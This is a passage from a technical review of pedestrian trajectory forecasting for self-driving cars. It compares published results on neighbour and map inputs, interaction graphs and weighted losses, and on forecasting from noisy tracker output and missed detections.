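| Snapshot, map and neighbours by collision risk | 0.548 | 1.196 |

Including the nearest neighbours lowered the average error by 3 per cent, and choosing neighbours by collision risk lowered it by 6 per cent. The choice of neighbours can therefore matter as much as including them at all. The map lowered the error by 13 per cent. Because Snapshot makes only one forecast, the gains cannot come from a lucky guess among many. However, the experiment does not separate cars from other pedestrians, so it does not show which of them helped.

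Neural networks also do better against the constant-velocity model in road traffic than on ETH/UCY, where none of the networks tested beat it when limited to a single forecast. Snapshot's best version improves on constant velocity by 24.5 centimetres, and still by 21 centimetres when neighbours are left out. Three general driving models, QCNet, Forecast-MAE and SIMPL, also beat constant velocity, with average errors of about 0.70 metres.

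Snapshot's lead over those three may be overstated. Its average error was lower on the new test set than on the original validation tracks (0.567 against 0.605 metres), while their errors and that of constant velocity were higher. Training on similar tracks may explain this. But the new samples overlap in time, and the paper does not report whether the team kept samples from the same walk together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If samples from one walk ended up in both sets, the test was too easy for Snapshot.

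### Close encounters with a car

In the nuScenes driving dataset, most pedestrians stay more than about 20 metres from the recording car, according to *Euro-PVI* (Bhattacharyya, Reino and colleagues, 2021). The team therefore recorded closer encounters in Brussels and Leuven. The driver returned to busy places such as railway stations at peak times, and a co-pilot tagged events in which the car or another road user changed speed or direction in response to the other. In these recordings, most pedestrians and cyclists came within about eight metres of the car.

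Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained four models with and without links between the recording car and the pedestrians and cyclists around it. Both versions kept the links among pedestrians and cyclists. On nuScenes, adding the car left the best-of-20 final displacement error after three seconds unchanged for all four models. This agrees with Makansi and colleagues' finding that Trajectron++ did not rely on neighbouring road users in that dataset. On Euro-PVI, adding the car lowered the error by one or two centimetres, for example from 0.56 to 0.54 metres for Trajectron++.

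The difference on Euro-PVI is only 2 to 4 per cent, although the paper calls it pronounced and the recordings were made specifically to capture such encounters. The scoring may hide part of the benefit, because a model with 20 forecasts can include one where the pedestrian stops and one where she walks on, even without the car as an input. Negative log-likelihood, which also depends on the probability a model assigns to each outcome, improved for every model on both datasets, though only slightly on nuScenes.

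### Traffic signals as an input

In the Waymo experiment, adding signals to the map input lowered the pedestrian forecast error by one centimetre, but adding them to the combined map and neighbour inputs did not change it.

On a harder set of interacting pairs, adding traffic signals to the map and neighbours appeared to make Ettinger and colleagues' joint forecasts worse for pedestrians, with the error rising from 2.22 to 2.73 metres. This result is probably based on very few people. The only pedestrian miss rates in the validation results are 0.86, 0.93 and 1.00, which match 12, 13 and 14 misses out of 14.

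Waymo's signal data describe the lights for car lanes, so the test provides little evidence about the value of a pedestrian's own light. In *Context-Aware Pedestrian Motion Prediction In Urban Intersections*, Habibi, Jaipuria and How (2018) added the state of the pedestrian light and the distance to the kerb to a statistical model, and its accuracy improved by 12.5 per cent. Because they added both inputs together, that figure does not show how much the light contributed. No published ablation appears to isolate the light's effect.

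For vehicles, adding traffic signals as an input improved forecasts by 2.6 to 7.4 per cent in *Knowledge-Informed Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction at Signalized Intersections for Infrastructure-to-Everything* (2025), with the larger gains at the end point. Drivers usually stop at a known line when the light is red, so the signal is unusually informative about where they will be.

### A joint forecast as a directed graph

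All the gains so far come from letting neighbours' past movements affect a forecast. A joint forecast must also link people's future movements, and the designer must decide whose movements depend on whose. Mészáros, Alonso-Mora and Kober (2025), in *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions*, tested several ways of making this choice within one network.

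Their model represents the scene as a graph with arrows between road users. An arrow from Ann to Ben means that the model forecasts Ann first and uses her future when it forecasts Ben. Ann is then one of Ben's parents. The arrows must not form a loop, or there would be nobody to start with. The joint probability is a product with one factor per road user:

$$P(Y_1,\ldots,Y_N\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P\big(Y_i\mid Y_{\text{parents of }i},\,X\big)$$

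Suppose Ann is walking along a pavement while Ben and Carl are about to step out of two shops in front of her. She keeps walking half the time and stops half the time. If she keeps walking, each man waits with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the other. If she stops, each waits with a probability of 10 per cent. With arrows from Ann to both men, the forecast is

$$P(A,B,C)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\,P(C\mid A)$$

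The chance that Ann keeps walking and both men wait is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5 per cent. A model without arrows would multiply three marginal probabilities of one half and get 12.5 per cent.

Reversing the arrows gives $P(B)\,P(C)\,P(A\mid B,C)$. Reversal makes no difference for two people, since $P(A)P(B\mid A)=P(B)P(A\mid B)$, but it can for three. Ben and Carl wait together 41 per cent of the time, because both respond to Ann. The reversed graph has no arrow between Ben and Carl, so it gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, that both wait. Adding an arrow from Ben to Carl would correct this.

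The graph also lets the model handle scenes with different numbers of road users. The forecaster is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into paths and can calculate the probability of each path. Its input and output must have the same length, so a single flow for the whole scene would need a fixed number of road users. With the graph, the model can apply the flow to one road user at a time, with the sum of the parents' encoded futures as an extra input. The graph also determines which road users exchange information about past movement.

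### Seven ways to draw the arrows

Mészáros and colleagues compared these rules:

| Rule | When an arrow runs from A to B |
|---|---|
| No links | Never |
| Learned freely | When the network, trained only to forecast well, predicts one |
| Distance | They are close together, and A is nearer the centre of B's view than B is of A's |
| Crossing | Their recorded paths cross, and A reaches the crossing point first |
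| Would have crossed | Their paths would cross if neither fell below a normal speed, and A in fact reached that point first |

The other two versions reverse the arrows of the crossing rules. Both crossing rules use recorded future movement, which is not available when forecasting, so the team trained a classifier to predict the arrows from past movement. The would-have-crossed rule is meant for cases such as when traffic keeps a pedestrian at the kerb and her path may never cross the car's.

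The team trained each version five times from different random starting points. The table gives the average joint best-of-6 ADE in metres, with the standard deviation over the five runs. For rounD, which covers German roundabouts, each row shows the result of testing at one location after training at the other two.

| Data | No links | Learned freely | Distance | Crossing | Would have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
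| Argoverse | 2.21 ± 0.05 | 4.48 ± 4.56 | 5.74 ± 7.06 | 2.21 ± 0.10 | 2.18 ± 0.02 |
| INTERACTION | 0.66 ± 0.06 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| nuScenes | 4.43 ± 0.11 | 5.48 ± 2.16 | 5.79 ± 2.92 | 4.31 ± 0.10 | 4.28 ± 0.09 |
| rounD, location 0 | 6.33 ± 0.43 | 7.23 ± 2.54 | 5.91 ± 0.23 | 5.89 ± 0.46 | 5.67 ± 0.30 |
| rounD, location 1 | 3.59 ± 0.23 | 4.30 ± 1.96 | 3.30 ± 0.23 | 3.48 ± 0.15 | 3.54 ± 0.24 |
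| rounD, location 2 | 3.37 ± 0.13 | 3.44 ± 0.34 | 3.41 ± 0.11 | 3.55 ± 0.21 | 3.56 ± 0.13 |

Defined links helped most at rounD location 0, where the would-have-crossed rule lowered the error by 10 per cent. The model had only 971 training examples there, against more than 11,000 for each of the other two locations, so a sensible rule may make up for scarce data. At location 1, the distance rule lowered the error by 8 per cent. On nuScenes, the would-have-crossed rule lowered it by 3 per cent, and on Argoverse the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On INTERACTION and at rounD location 2, no rule improved on the model without links, even though INTERACTION consists of crowded scenes chosen for their interactions.

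A rule that lowers the distance error can still make the predicted probabilities worse. At location 0, the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, rose from −53 without links to −4 with the would-have-crossed rule. On nuScenes, the crossing rule reduced the distance error and also lowered the negative log-likelihood from 542 to 349.

Models with freely learned links had a higher average error than models without links on every dataset, from 2 per cent higher at location 2 to twice as high on Argoverse. The standard deviations suggest that failed training runs cause much of this. Four runs at 2.2 metres and one at 13.6 would produce the Argoverse average of 4.48 and standard deviation of 4.56. Similarly, four runs near 4.4 metres and one near 9.8 would fit the nuScenes figures. If so, freely learned links usually worked about as well as no links but made training unreliable.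 The distance rule had the same problem on these two datasets.

Reversing the arrows rarely changed the error much, and Mészáros and colleagues conclude that having a link matters more than its direction. At location 0, however, reversal raised the error by about half a metre under both crossing rules.

The choice of network mattered more than any of these rules. AutoBots, an attention-based model, had an error of 3.43 metres on nuScenes, 0.85 metres lower than that of the best version in the table. Adding links reduced the AutoBots error by only 0.15 metres.

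These experiments do not establish how links affect predictions for pedestrians. The error figures combine all types of road user, the roundabout tests focus on drivers waiting to enter, and the same rules apply to every pair. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that encounters with vulnerable road users may need different rules.

### A different loss at one junction

Changing what a model trains for can help more than giving it new inputs. Avineri and colleagues tested both at the junction in Aachen where they combined time-to-collision (TTC) with crossing zones. Their weighted loss puts extra emphasis on large errors. For an error $e$ along either coordinate axis, the penalty is

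$$\ell(e)=\begin{cases}e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le 1\text{ m}\\ 1.2\,e^2 & \text{if } |e|>1\text{ m}\end{cases}$$

An error of half a metre costs 0.25, as before, while one of 1.5 metres costs 2.70 instead of 2.25.

Because averages can hide rare large errors, the evaluation also included a count of exceedances, which are forecasts with an ADE or FDE over one metre. The one-metre limit was chosen for this evaluation and is not an established safety threshold. The test set has 59,095 samples, each with a single forecast of the next 2.4 seconds.

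| Loss | Inputs | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | ADE over 1 m | FDE over 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Positions | 0.210 | 0.550 | 247 | 7,521 |
| Standard | Positions, TTC and zones | 0.205 | 0.545 | 213 | 7,271 |
| Weighted | Positions | 0.190 | 0.503 | 161 | 6,033 |
| Weighted | Positions, TTC and zones | 0.184 | 0.491 | 107 | 5,655 |

The weighted loss alone lowered the ADE by 2 centimetres, and adding the new inputs lowered it by another 0.6 centimetres. The inputs look more useful when judged by the number of forecasts with an ADE over one metre. They cut that number by 33.5 per cent when used with the weighted loss, about the same proportion as the weighted loss alone had, but by only 14 per cent when used with the standard loss.

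These counts are less reliable than the sample size suggests, because the 59,095 samples come from at most about 420 pedestrians and a new sample starts every 0.2 seconds. One person who turns sharply can therefore cause several exceedances in a row, and the drop from 161 to 107 may reflect only a few people. Final errors over one metre are much more common, occurring in almost 10 per cent of even the best model's forecasts.

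The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the inputs, because the model with TTC and zones has a different architecture from the one with positions alone. When the team fed the same inputs into the ordinary LSTM without compressing them first, its ADE rose from 0.210 to 1.562 metres, possibly because of the large placeholder values for vehicles not on a collision course. The team also chose the settings of the weighted loss using the model with the extra inputs, which may slightly favour that model.

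All the data come from this one junction, and the paper reports no repeated runs. TTC and crossing zones always appear together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Training on the wrong streets

The source of the training data can matter more than whether a model includes vehicles. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained Trajectron++ on nuScenes and tested it on Euro-PVI, its final error was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for a version trained on Euro-PVI. This nine-centimetre difference is more than four times the gain from adding the car.

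*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) found that models trained away from traffic performed poorly in it. The study replayed about four hours of sensor recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia, through its driving software, and tested four networks trained on ETH/UCY or the Stanford data. With one forecast each, the networks had average errors of 1.75 to 2.59 metres, compared with 1.61 metres for a constant-velocity model. MUSE-VAE, the only one of the four that used a map as input, had the largest error, so what a network learns from maps of one place may not carry over to another.

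This experiment does not test interaction modelling, since only one of the four networks, PECNet, took neighbours into account. GATraj normally does too, but Zabolotnii and colleagues had to remove its interaction module to run it on their hardware. The forecasts also started from imperfect tracks. The result still contrasts with Snapshot's, and suggests that a network needs training on road traffic before it can beat constant velocity there.

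*A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) concentrates on pedestrians and vehicles that share space. On this benchmark, Trajectron++ had a pedestrian ADE of 0.96 metres and an FDE of 1.93 metres, compared with averages of 0.38 and 0.93 metres on ETH/UCY. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher errors mainly to the complexity of close encounters with vehicles.

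Other causes are just as plausible. The dataset has only 457 pedestrians for training and testing. It leaves out stationary objects, which are easy to forecast. Its positions were reconstructed from surveillance video and are off by 0.28 metres on average. The benchmark also lacks a version of the model that ignores vehicles, and even a constant velocity baseline, so it cannot show how much interaction modelling helps.

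### Gains by dataset and input

The table collects the comparisons that do measure a gain. Errors in metres are comparable only between rows with the same source, dataset and measure. The last column marks results whose percentages are not directly comparable with the others either:

- B: the score uses the best of several forecasts.
- C: the result pools cyclists with pedestrians.
- V: the result pools vehicles with pedestrians and cyclists.
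- M: the comparison changes more than one thing at once.

| Source | Data | What was added | Measure | Error before → after (m) | Change | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uhlemann and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | Nearest neighbours | ADE, 6 s | 0.583 → 0.565 | −3% | |
| | Argoverse 2 | Neighbours by collision risk | ADE, 6 s | 0.583 → 0.548 | −6% | |
| | Argoverse 2 | Map | ADE, 6 s | 0.647 → 0.565 | −13% | |
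| Ettinger and colleagues | Waymo | Neighbours, without map | ADE, 8 s | 0.73 → 0.74 | +1% | B |
| | Waymo | Neighbours, with map | ADE, 8 s | 0.66 → 0.63 | −5% | B |
| | Waymo | Map, without neighbours | ADE, 8 s | 0.73 → 0.66 | −10% | B |
| | Waymo | Car-lane signals, with map and neighbours | ADE, 8 s | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0% | B |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | nuScenes | Recording car, in Trajectron++ | FDE, 3 s | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0% | B, C |
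| | Euro-PVI | Recording car, in Trajectron++ | FDE, 3 s | 0.56 → 0.54 | −4% | B, C |
| Habibi and colleagues | Car recordings by MIT | Pedestrian light and kerb distance | Accuracy | Not in metres | 12.5% better | M |
| Avineri and colleagues | inD, one junction | Weighted loss, no new input | ADE, 2.4 s | 0.210 → 0.190 | −10% | |
| | inD, one junction | TTC and crossing zones | ADE, 2.4 s | 0.190 → 0.184 | −3% | M |
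| Mészáros and colleagues | Argoverse | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 6 s | 2.21 → 2.18 | −1% | B, V |
| | INTERACTION | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 3 s | 0.66 → 0.68 | +3% | B, V |
| | nuScenes | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 6 s | 4.43 → 4.28 | −3% | B, V |
| | rounD, location 0 | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 5 s | 6.33 → 5.67 | −10% | B, V |
| | rounD, location 1 | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 5 s | 3.59 → 3.54 | −1% | B, V |
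| | rounD, location 2 | Would-have-crossed links | Joint ADE, 5 s | 3.37 → 3.56 | +6% | B, V |

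## Forecasts from detected and tracked people

Almost all the forecasts described so far start from tracks that annotators or offline software have cleaned up, as in Social LSTM and the usual benchmarks. A car on the road has to forecast from its own tracker's live output, which can miss people, misplace them or mix up their identities.

### How a tracker links detections

In each new frame, the detector outputs boxes without identities. The tracker predicts the current position of each existing track, usually by assuming constant velocity, and scores how poorly each track matches each new detection, for example by the distance between them. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. An unmatched detection may start a new track, and an unmatched track can continue on its predicted path for a short time before the tracker drops it.

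Suppose the woman and the man with the pushchair are passing each other, and the detector finds two people, A and B, 0.6 metres apart. The table gives the distance in metres from each track's predicted position to A and to B.

| Track | Detection A | Detection B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Man | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The tracker pairs the woman with A and the man with B because the total distance is 0.9 metres, compared with 1.0 for the alternative. Measurement noise could easily account for the difference. If the choice is wrong, the woman's track continues on the man, which is called an identity switch. The forecaster receives two definite tracks either way, with no sign that the decision was close.

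Crowding makes such mistakes more likely. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (Yu and Zhou, 2021) examines a drone video in which two pedestrians came so close that the detector drew a single box around both. The tracker assigned the box to one of them and lost the other. When they separated, it attached the remaining track to the wrong person.

### How tracking errors reach the forecast

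If the detector misses the target completely, the model makes no forecast for her. If it misses a neighbour, the model treats that part of the street as empty. The opposite error occurred in another of Yu and Zhou's videos, where a swaying tree produced a track that an interaction model would have treated as one more person to avoid.

Small position errors grow quickly with extrapolation. Rearranging the constant velocity formula shows why:

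$$\hat p^{\,8+k}=(k+1)\,p^8-k\,p^7$$

If the last two positions have independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ along one axis, the forecast $k$ steps ahead has an error of $\sigma\sqrt{(k+1)^2+k^2}$. After twelve steps this is 17.7 times $\sigma$, so an error of 5 centimetres in each position becomes 88 centimetres. Estimating the velocity from the first and last of the eight positions reduces the factor to 3.2 and the error to 16 centimetres. Older observations can therefore help when tracks are noisy, even though several models did just as well with one or two observations on clean tracks.

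An identity switch at the last step is worse. If it moves the woman's apparent position by 0.6 metres, the endpoint of the constant velocity forecast shifts by 13 × 0.6 = 7.8 metres.

When a track breaks, the person's history starts again. If a forecaster needs the full 3.2 seconds of observations, a car at 50 km/h travels about 44 metres before the next forecast. In the zebra crossing example, the car was 55 metres away. If the woman's track restarted at that moment, the first new forecast would arrive when the car was 11 metres from the crossing, but the car needs 14 metres to stop. A system can also discard a history it has, as a test car's software did before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Forecasters that accept short histories avoid this delay but depend on a few noisy positions.

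Forecasts that also use neighbours' tracks are more exposed to all these errors. If each track independently has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error, a forecast that uses the target and ten neighbours has a 43 per cent chance of including at least one bad track, compared with 5 per cent for the target alone. A bad neighbour track may do little harm if the model gives it little weight, but the gains from modelling neighbours in road traffic were only a few per cent. No published experiment appears to test whether those gains persist on tracked input.

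### Missed vehicles and linking errors

Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, measured how much forecasters' performance drops when their input comes from real perception systems instead of the nuScenes annotations. One of the forecasters was LaPred, a 2021 network that uses lanes and neighbouring road users. The study covers cars, trucks and buses, but not pedestrians or cyclists.

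Ordinary displacement error cannot measure the loss because it leaves out vehicles the detector missed. Xu and colleagues therefore used mean forecasting average precision, a score that would be 1 for a perfect system. A forecast counts as correct if the vehicle's detected current position is within two metres of the true one and the best of the model's forecasts ends within four metres of the true end point. Missed vehicles lower the recall, which is the share of real vehicles with a correct forecast. False detections and bad forecasts lower the precision, which is the share of the model's outputs that are correct. The score combines precision across levels of recall, then averages over the three classes.

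The table gives LaPred's results with different inputs. The share of missed positions is calculated from the error counts and tracking accuracy that Xu and colleagues published.

| Input | Score | Best-of-K ADE, matched vehicles (m) | Positions missed | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positions and identities | 0.757 | 1.21 | 0% | 0 |
| True positions, linked by a tracker | 0.730 | 1.35 | 0% | 165 |
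| Three lidar systems | 0.227–0.317 | 1.60–2.14 | 49–60% | 2–79 |
| Four camera systems | 0.142–0.198 | 1.89–2.24 | 65–69% | 3–27 |

Linking errors alone barely lowered LaPred's score, whereas replacing the true positions with real detections reduced it by more than half. Missed vehicles seem to explain most of this drop. If a camera system detects a third of the vehicles and LaPred forecasts those as well as it does with perfect input, its score should be roughly a third of 0.757, or 0.25. The actual scores are somewhat lower and the errors on matched vehicles are higher, so LaPred's forecasts were also worse for the vehicles that were detected.

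A second experiment added artificial errors to the true tracks. Misplaced positions harmed the forecasts more than identity switches or misses did, but Xu and colleagues had excluded misses at the current moment because these make a forecast impossible.

Retraining LaPred on the output of a lidar system raised its score only from 0.317 to 0.339. Retraining can help a forecaster handle noisy positions, but the forecaster still has no way to forecast a vehicle missing from its input.

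The ranking of these errors may not hold for pedestrians. Two cars in neighbouring lanes have centres about three metres apart, while two people can pass within half a metre, so a tracker is more likely to confuse two people. People are also smaller and more easily hidden from view. The small effect of linking errors may therefore be specific to vehicles, while missed detections are likely to be at least as serious for people as for vehicles.

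### Forecasting people from raw video

Yu and Zhou ran a detector, a tracker and an LSTM forecaster on the drone videos of the Stanford dataset. With true tracks, the forecaster had an error of 1.18. With tracked input, the error was close to this only when they tested the best-tracked tenth of the people or fewer. The error rose as they included worse tracks, and even under the loosest matching rule the tracker accounted for only 46 per cent of the people. Their error formula averages squared distances, so their values cannot be compared with the ADEs in other papers.

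People look tiny in the drone videos, and standard detectors failed on them, so Yu and Zhou used one that detects moving pixels. Camera shake also triggered it. People look larger in footage from a car, but the camera is low, so a parked van or another person can hide them.

Their remedy, called re-tracking, uses the forecasts to repair the tracks:

1. The forecaster extends each track from every position, using a smoothed velocity.
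2. The algorithm compares the forecast attached to each existing track with the new forecast from each detected position.
3. It links positions whose forecasts agree about where the person is going, and drops short tracks that never find a match.

When a man and a woman merge into one detection box and separate again, the woman's forecast from before the meeting should agree with her forecast from after it, even if the man is now closer to her last known position. Re-tracking on this basis cut identity switches on the Stanford videos from 3,611 to 1,246 and raised the share of people accounted for from 46 to 54 per cent. However, missed positions rose from 45,159 to 47,242, partly because the method discards tracks too short to forecast from, including those of people who have only just come into view.

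### Keeping more than one possible link

Re-tracking still commits to one set of links, whereas *MTP* (Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) keeps several. In the example of the woman and the man, it would store both the 0.9-metre pairing and the 1.0-metre pairing and forecast from each. It then groups similar forecasts and keeps one from each group, so that the planner does not receive hundreds.

They first measured how much tracking errors worsen single-track forecasts. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, they forecast the positions of cars, pedestrians and cyclists just one second ahead. For objects with an identity switch, the best-of-20 ADE was 0.100 metres with true tracks and 2.820 metres with tracked input. This 28-fold increase is based on only 33 objects. For 330 objects with broken or badly matched tracks, the error rose from 0.177 to 1.621 metres.

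The error after identity switches fell from 2.820 to 0.747 metres with 20 sets of links and the same number of forecasts. Over all objects, it fell only from 0.185 to 0.162 metres, because switches were rare. Best-of-20 scoring also favours this method, because one forecast from the right set of links is enough for a good score.

The test on people avoided this problem because it allowed only one forecast. It used Social LSTM on WILDTRACK, a set of recordings from seven cameras at about head height in a busy square in Zurich. Keeping 20 sets of links lowered the ADE from 1.024 to 0.852, re-tracking lowered it to 0.893, and doing both lowered it to 0.770. This 25 per cent reduction is larger than any gain from adding neighbours to a pedestrian forecast in road traffic. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests that better handling of tracks deserves at least as much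 effort as better interaction encoders.

On KITTI, going from one set of links to 20 slowed tracking from 207 frames per second to 8, which is below the ten scans per second that many lidar sensors deliver.

Affinity-based forecasting gives the forecaster the tracker's table of costs, or a similar table of how well detections match across frames, instead of choosing between pairings first. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (2022), also led by Weng, reports that this reduced errors by up to 57.9 per cent overall and up to 88.6 per cent in cases with tracking errors, compared with forecasting from finished tracks.

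*Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that links each new detection to the most plausible detections from the previous frame and updates a hidden state along each possible link. The network then sums the updated states, giving more weight to better matches. If a detection could be either of two people, its hidden state contains some of both histories. These steps improved forecasts of non-linear paths three seconds ahead by 3.2 to 4.1 per cent, depending on the detector.

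The larger figures are the best cases from a comparison with the standard pipeline, while Zhang and colleagues' smaller figures measure the gain from adding two components to a forecaster. Both headline results combine pedestrians and vehicles. Both methods need the correct detection to be among the candidates, so they help when it is unclear which detection belongs to which track but do little for people the detector misses.

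### Forecasting straight from detections

Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2024), in *RealTraj*, removed identities from the input completely. Their network receives every detected position from the last few seconds as a point with a time stamp. To choose a target, it shifts the coordinates so that one person in the latest frame is at the origin. Attention between the points then has to work out which earlier ones belong to the target and which belong to neighbours. Training has two stages:

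1. The network learns from simulated crowds in which the team has removed identities, deleted some positions and added noise to others. While learning to forecast, it also practises filling in the deleted positions, correcting the noisy ones and recovering who is who.
2. It continues on real detections without identities. At each future step, the loss measures the distance from the forecast to the nearest real person. Because the nearest person may change from step to step, an extra term penalises sudden changes of velocity.

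Training the model to fill in or correct positions reduced its errors. On JRDB, a dataset recorded by a robot moving among people, the ADE with some detections missing was 0.42 metres, against 0.51 for a version without this training. With complete input, the errors were 0.36 and 0.41 metres. A version trained with identities had an error of 0.35 metres, so leaving identities out of training barely increased the error.

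On a version of ETH/UCY with many observations removed, RealTraj had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.30 metres. EqMotion, the best of six track-based forecasters in the comparison, had an ADE of 0.45 metres after another network filled in the missing observations. Most of the difference comes from the Hotel scene, where RealTraj's error was 0.20 metres and EqMotion's was 0.72.

Simulated identity switches did not change RealTraj's forecasts because its input has no identities to swap. The network can still attribute one person's earlier positions to another when the two walk close together. Fujii and colleagues also simulated the other errors in these robustness tests, by deleting positions at random and adding random noise, whereas real detectors tend to miss the same person for several frames in a row, usually when something blocks the view.

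RealTraj can only forecast the trajectories of people detected in the latest frame. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would like to extend the method to people who were visible earlier but are hidden when the forecast is made.

### Rebuilding a history without identities

*HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) provides a fallback for moments when tracking fails. It stores a map for each past frame showing which lanes had road users on or near them, rather than treating the past as a cloud of points. To forecast a car's path, the model starts from the car's current position, speed and heading. It then searches the previous map for where the car probably was, then the map before that, until it has covered the past three seconds. The forecast uses this reconstructed path and the street map.

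The table gives best-of-6 errors in metres on the Argoverse 2 test data. QCNet is the forecaster on which HiMAP builds.

| Model | Tracks available | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | Yes | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| QCNet | No | 2.00 | 3.23 |
| QCNet, retrained for missing tracks | No | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| HiMAP | No | 0.68 | 1.33 |

Removing the tracks tripled QCNet's average error, but retraining removed most of the increase, so much of it came from unfamiliar input. HiMAP's advantage is therefore the further reduction in error from 0.77 to 0.68 metres, which brings it close to QCNet with perfect tracks.

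The team also measured how long QCNet, which forecasts from tracked histories, needs to become more accurate than HiMAP after losing every history. It needed 1.3 seconds of new tracking by average error and 1.4 seconds by final error. A car at 50 km/h covers 19 metres in 1.4 seconds, which is less than half the 44 metres it covers while waiting for a full pedestrian history but still more than its stopping distance.

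HiMAP was tested on clean data with only the identities removed, so the test does not show how well the method works when a detector misses or misplaces road users. The model is also given the target's current velocity, which is a large part of the information a track history provides. It stores past observations on lanes, which suits cars better than people who cross lanes or walk beside them, and the results do not separate pedestrians from vehicles.

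### Passing on the tracker's uncertainty

A method from August 2026 keeps the tracker and adds an estimate of how far to trust each position. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, replace each observed point with a bell curve, whose spread has two sources. One is the detection itself: a detection with a confidence of 0.25 gets twice the standard deviation of one with a confidence of 1. The other is doubt about which detection belongs to the track. The method turns the pairing costs $c_k$ into weights and measures how far apart the candidates $\mu_k$ lie:

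$$w_k=\frac{e^{-c_k}}{\sum_j e^{-c_j}},\qquad \Sigma=\sum_k w_k\Sigma_k+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^{\top}$$

Here $\Sigma_k$ is the uncertainty of detection $k$ and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted average position. In the example of the woman and the man, the woman's costs of 0.4 and 0.5 give weights of 0.525 and 0.475, leaving out a step that rescales the costs. Since A and B are 0.6 metres apart, the doubt about which of them is the woman adds a standard deviation of 0.3 metres along the line between them, which signals to the forecaster that the decision was close.

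During training, the team adds errors that change gradually between frames, because a tracker that is half a metre off in one frame will probably be off in a similar direction in the next. A second network, the teacher, receives the tracks without these errors, and the forecaster learns to match both the teacher's average forecast and the recorded path.

The team tested three existing forecasters on real tracker output from a surveillance camera above a street in Oxford. The table gives the best-of-20 ADE in metres. In every version, both the input positions and the forecasts included uncertainty.

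| Training | VISTA | MART | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 1.57 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clean tracks, with smoothed input at test time | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Output of the same tracker | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Clean tracks with added drift | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Added drift and a teacher | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The errors fell by 37 to 64 per cent between the first row and the last, mostly because of training with drift. In a separate comparison, VISTA trained with added noise had an error of 0.72 metres without uncertainty in its input or output and 0.64 metres with both, so the uncertainty estimate contributes a modest part of the gain. For VISTA, simple smoothing achieved most of the improvement without retraining.

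The forecasts' uncertainty estimates also became more accurate. VISTA's 95 per cent regions, which should contain the true position 95 per cent of the time, contained it 26 per cent of the time after training on clean tracks and 86 per cent with the full method. A planner that relied on the regions from clean-track training would have left far too little room around people.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues state that missing observations and completed identity switches are outside their method's scope. The method can widen the uncertainty around a doubtful position, but it needs a position to start from. The training and test footage came from earlier and later parts of the same video, so the results do not show how well the method would work on another street.

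### Joint training from sensors to forecasts

End-to-end systems train detection, tracking and forecasting as one network. The stages pass along feature vectors instead of coordinates. These vectors can retain more of what the sensors recorded, such as signs that a car is partly hidden. In principle, training can then use forecast errors to improve the detector too.

Xu, Chambon and colleagues compared two such systems, ViP3D and UniAD, with LaPred. They gave LaPred the vehicles that each system had detected and tracked, and allowed six forecasts per vehicle. LaPred scored 0.113 against ViP3D's 0.034, and 0.143 against UniAD's 0.117, although it had not been trained on either system's output. But UniAD was more accurate on the vehicles that could be matched, with a best-of-6 ADE of 1.84 metres against LaPred's 2.50. Joint training had not solved the problem of imperfect input, but ViP3D and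 UniAD are camera systems from 2023, and the comparison gives little evidence of how newer systems perform or how any of them handle pedestrians.

Joint training also does little to solve the problem of hidden people. A network can use faint evidence that a separate detector would discard, such as a pair of feet visible under a van, but it has no such evidence when the person is completely hidden.

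### People hidden until the last moment

Trackers often lose people who disappear from view and come back. In *Quo Vadis*, Dendorfer, Yugay and colleagues (2022) reported that leading camera-based trackers bridged fewer than 10 per cent of gaps longer than three seconds. Shorter gaps are still difficult. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same lidar detections from JRDB. After one second without a detection, the best tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place in 45 per cent of cases, the second best in 37 per cent, and the other five in less than 1 per cent each. A version given the person's true identity and movement reached 87 per cent.

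The very low figures are partly due to the trackers' settings. Many trackers stop publishing a position soon after detections stop, because a wrong position would lower their benchmark score. When detections returned after half a second, three trackers that had almost never published a valid position throughout the gap still recovered the right identity in 60 to 79 per cent of cases. A neighbour who walks behind a van therefore disappears from the forecaster's input and then reappears with her old history, and until she reappears, an interaction model makes its forecasts as if she were not there.

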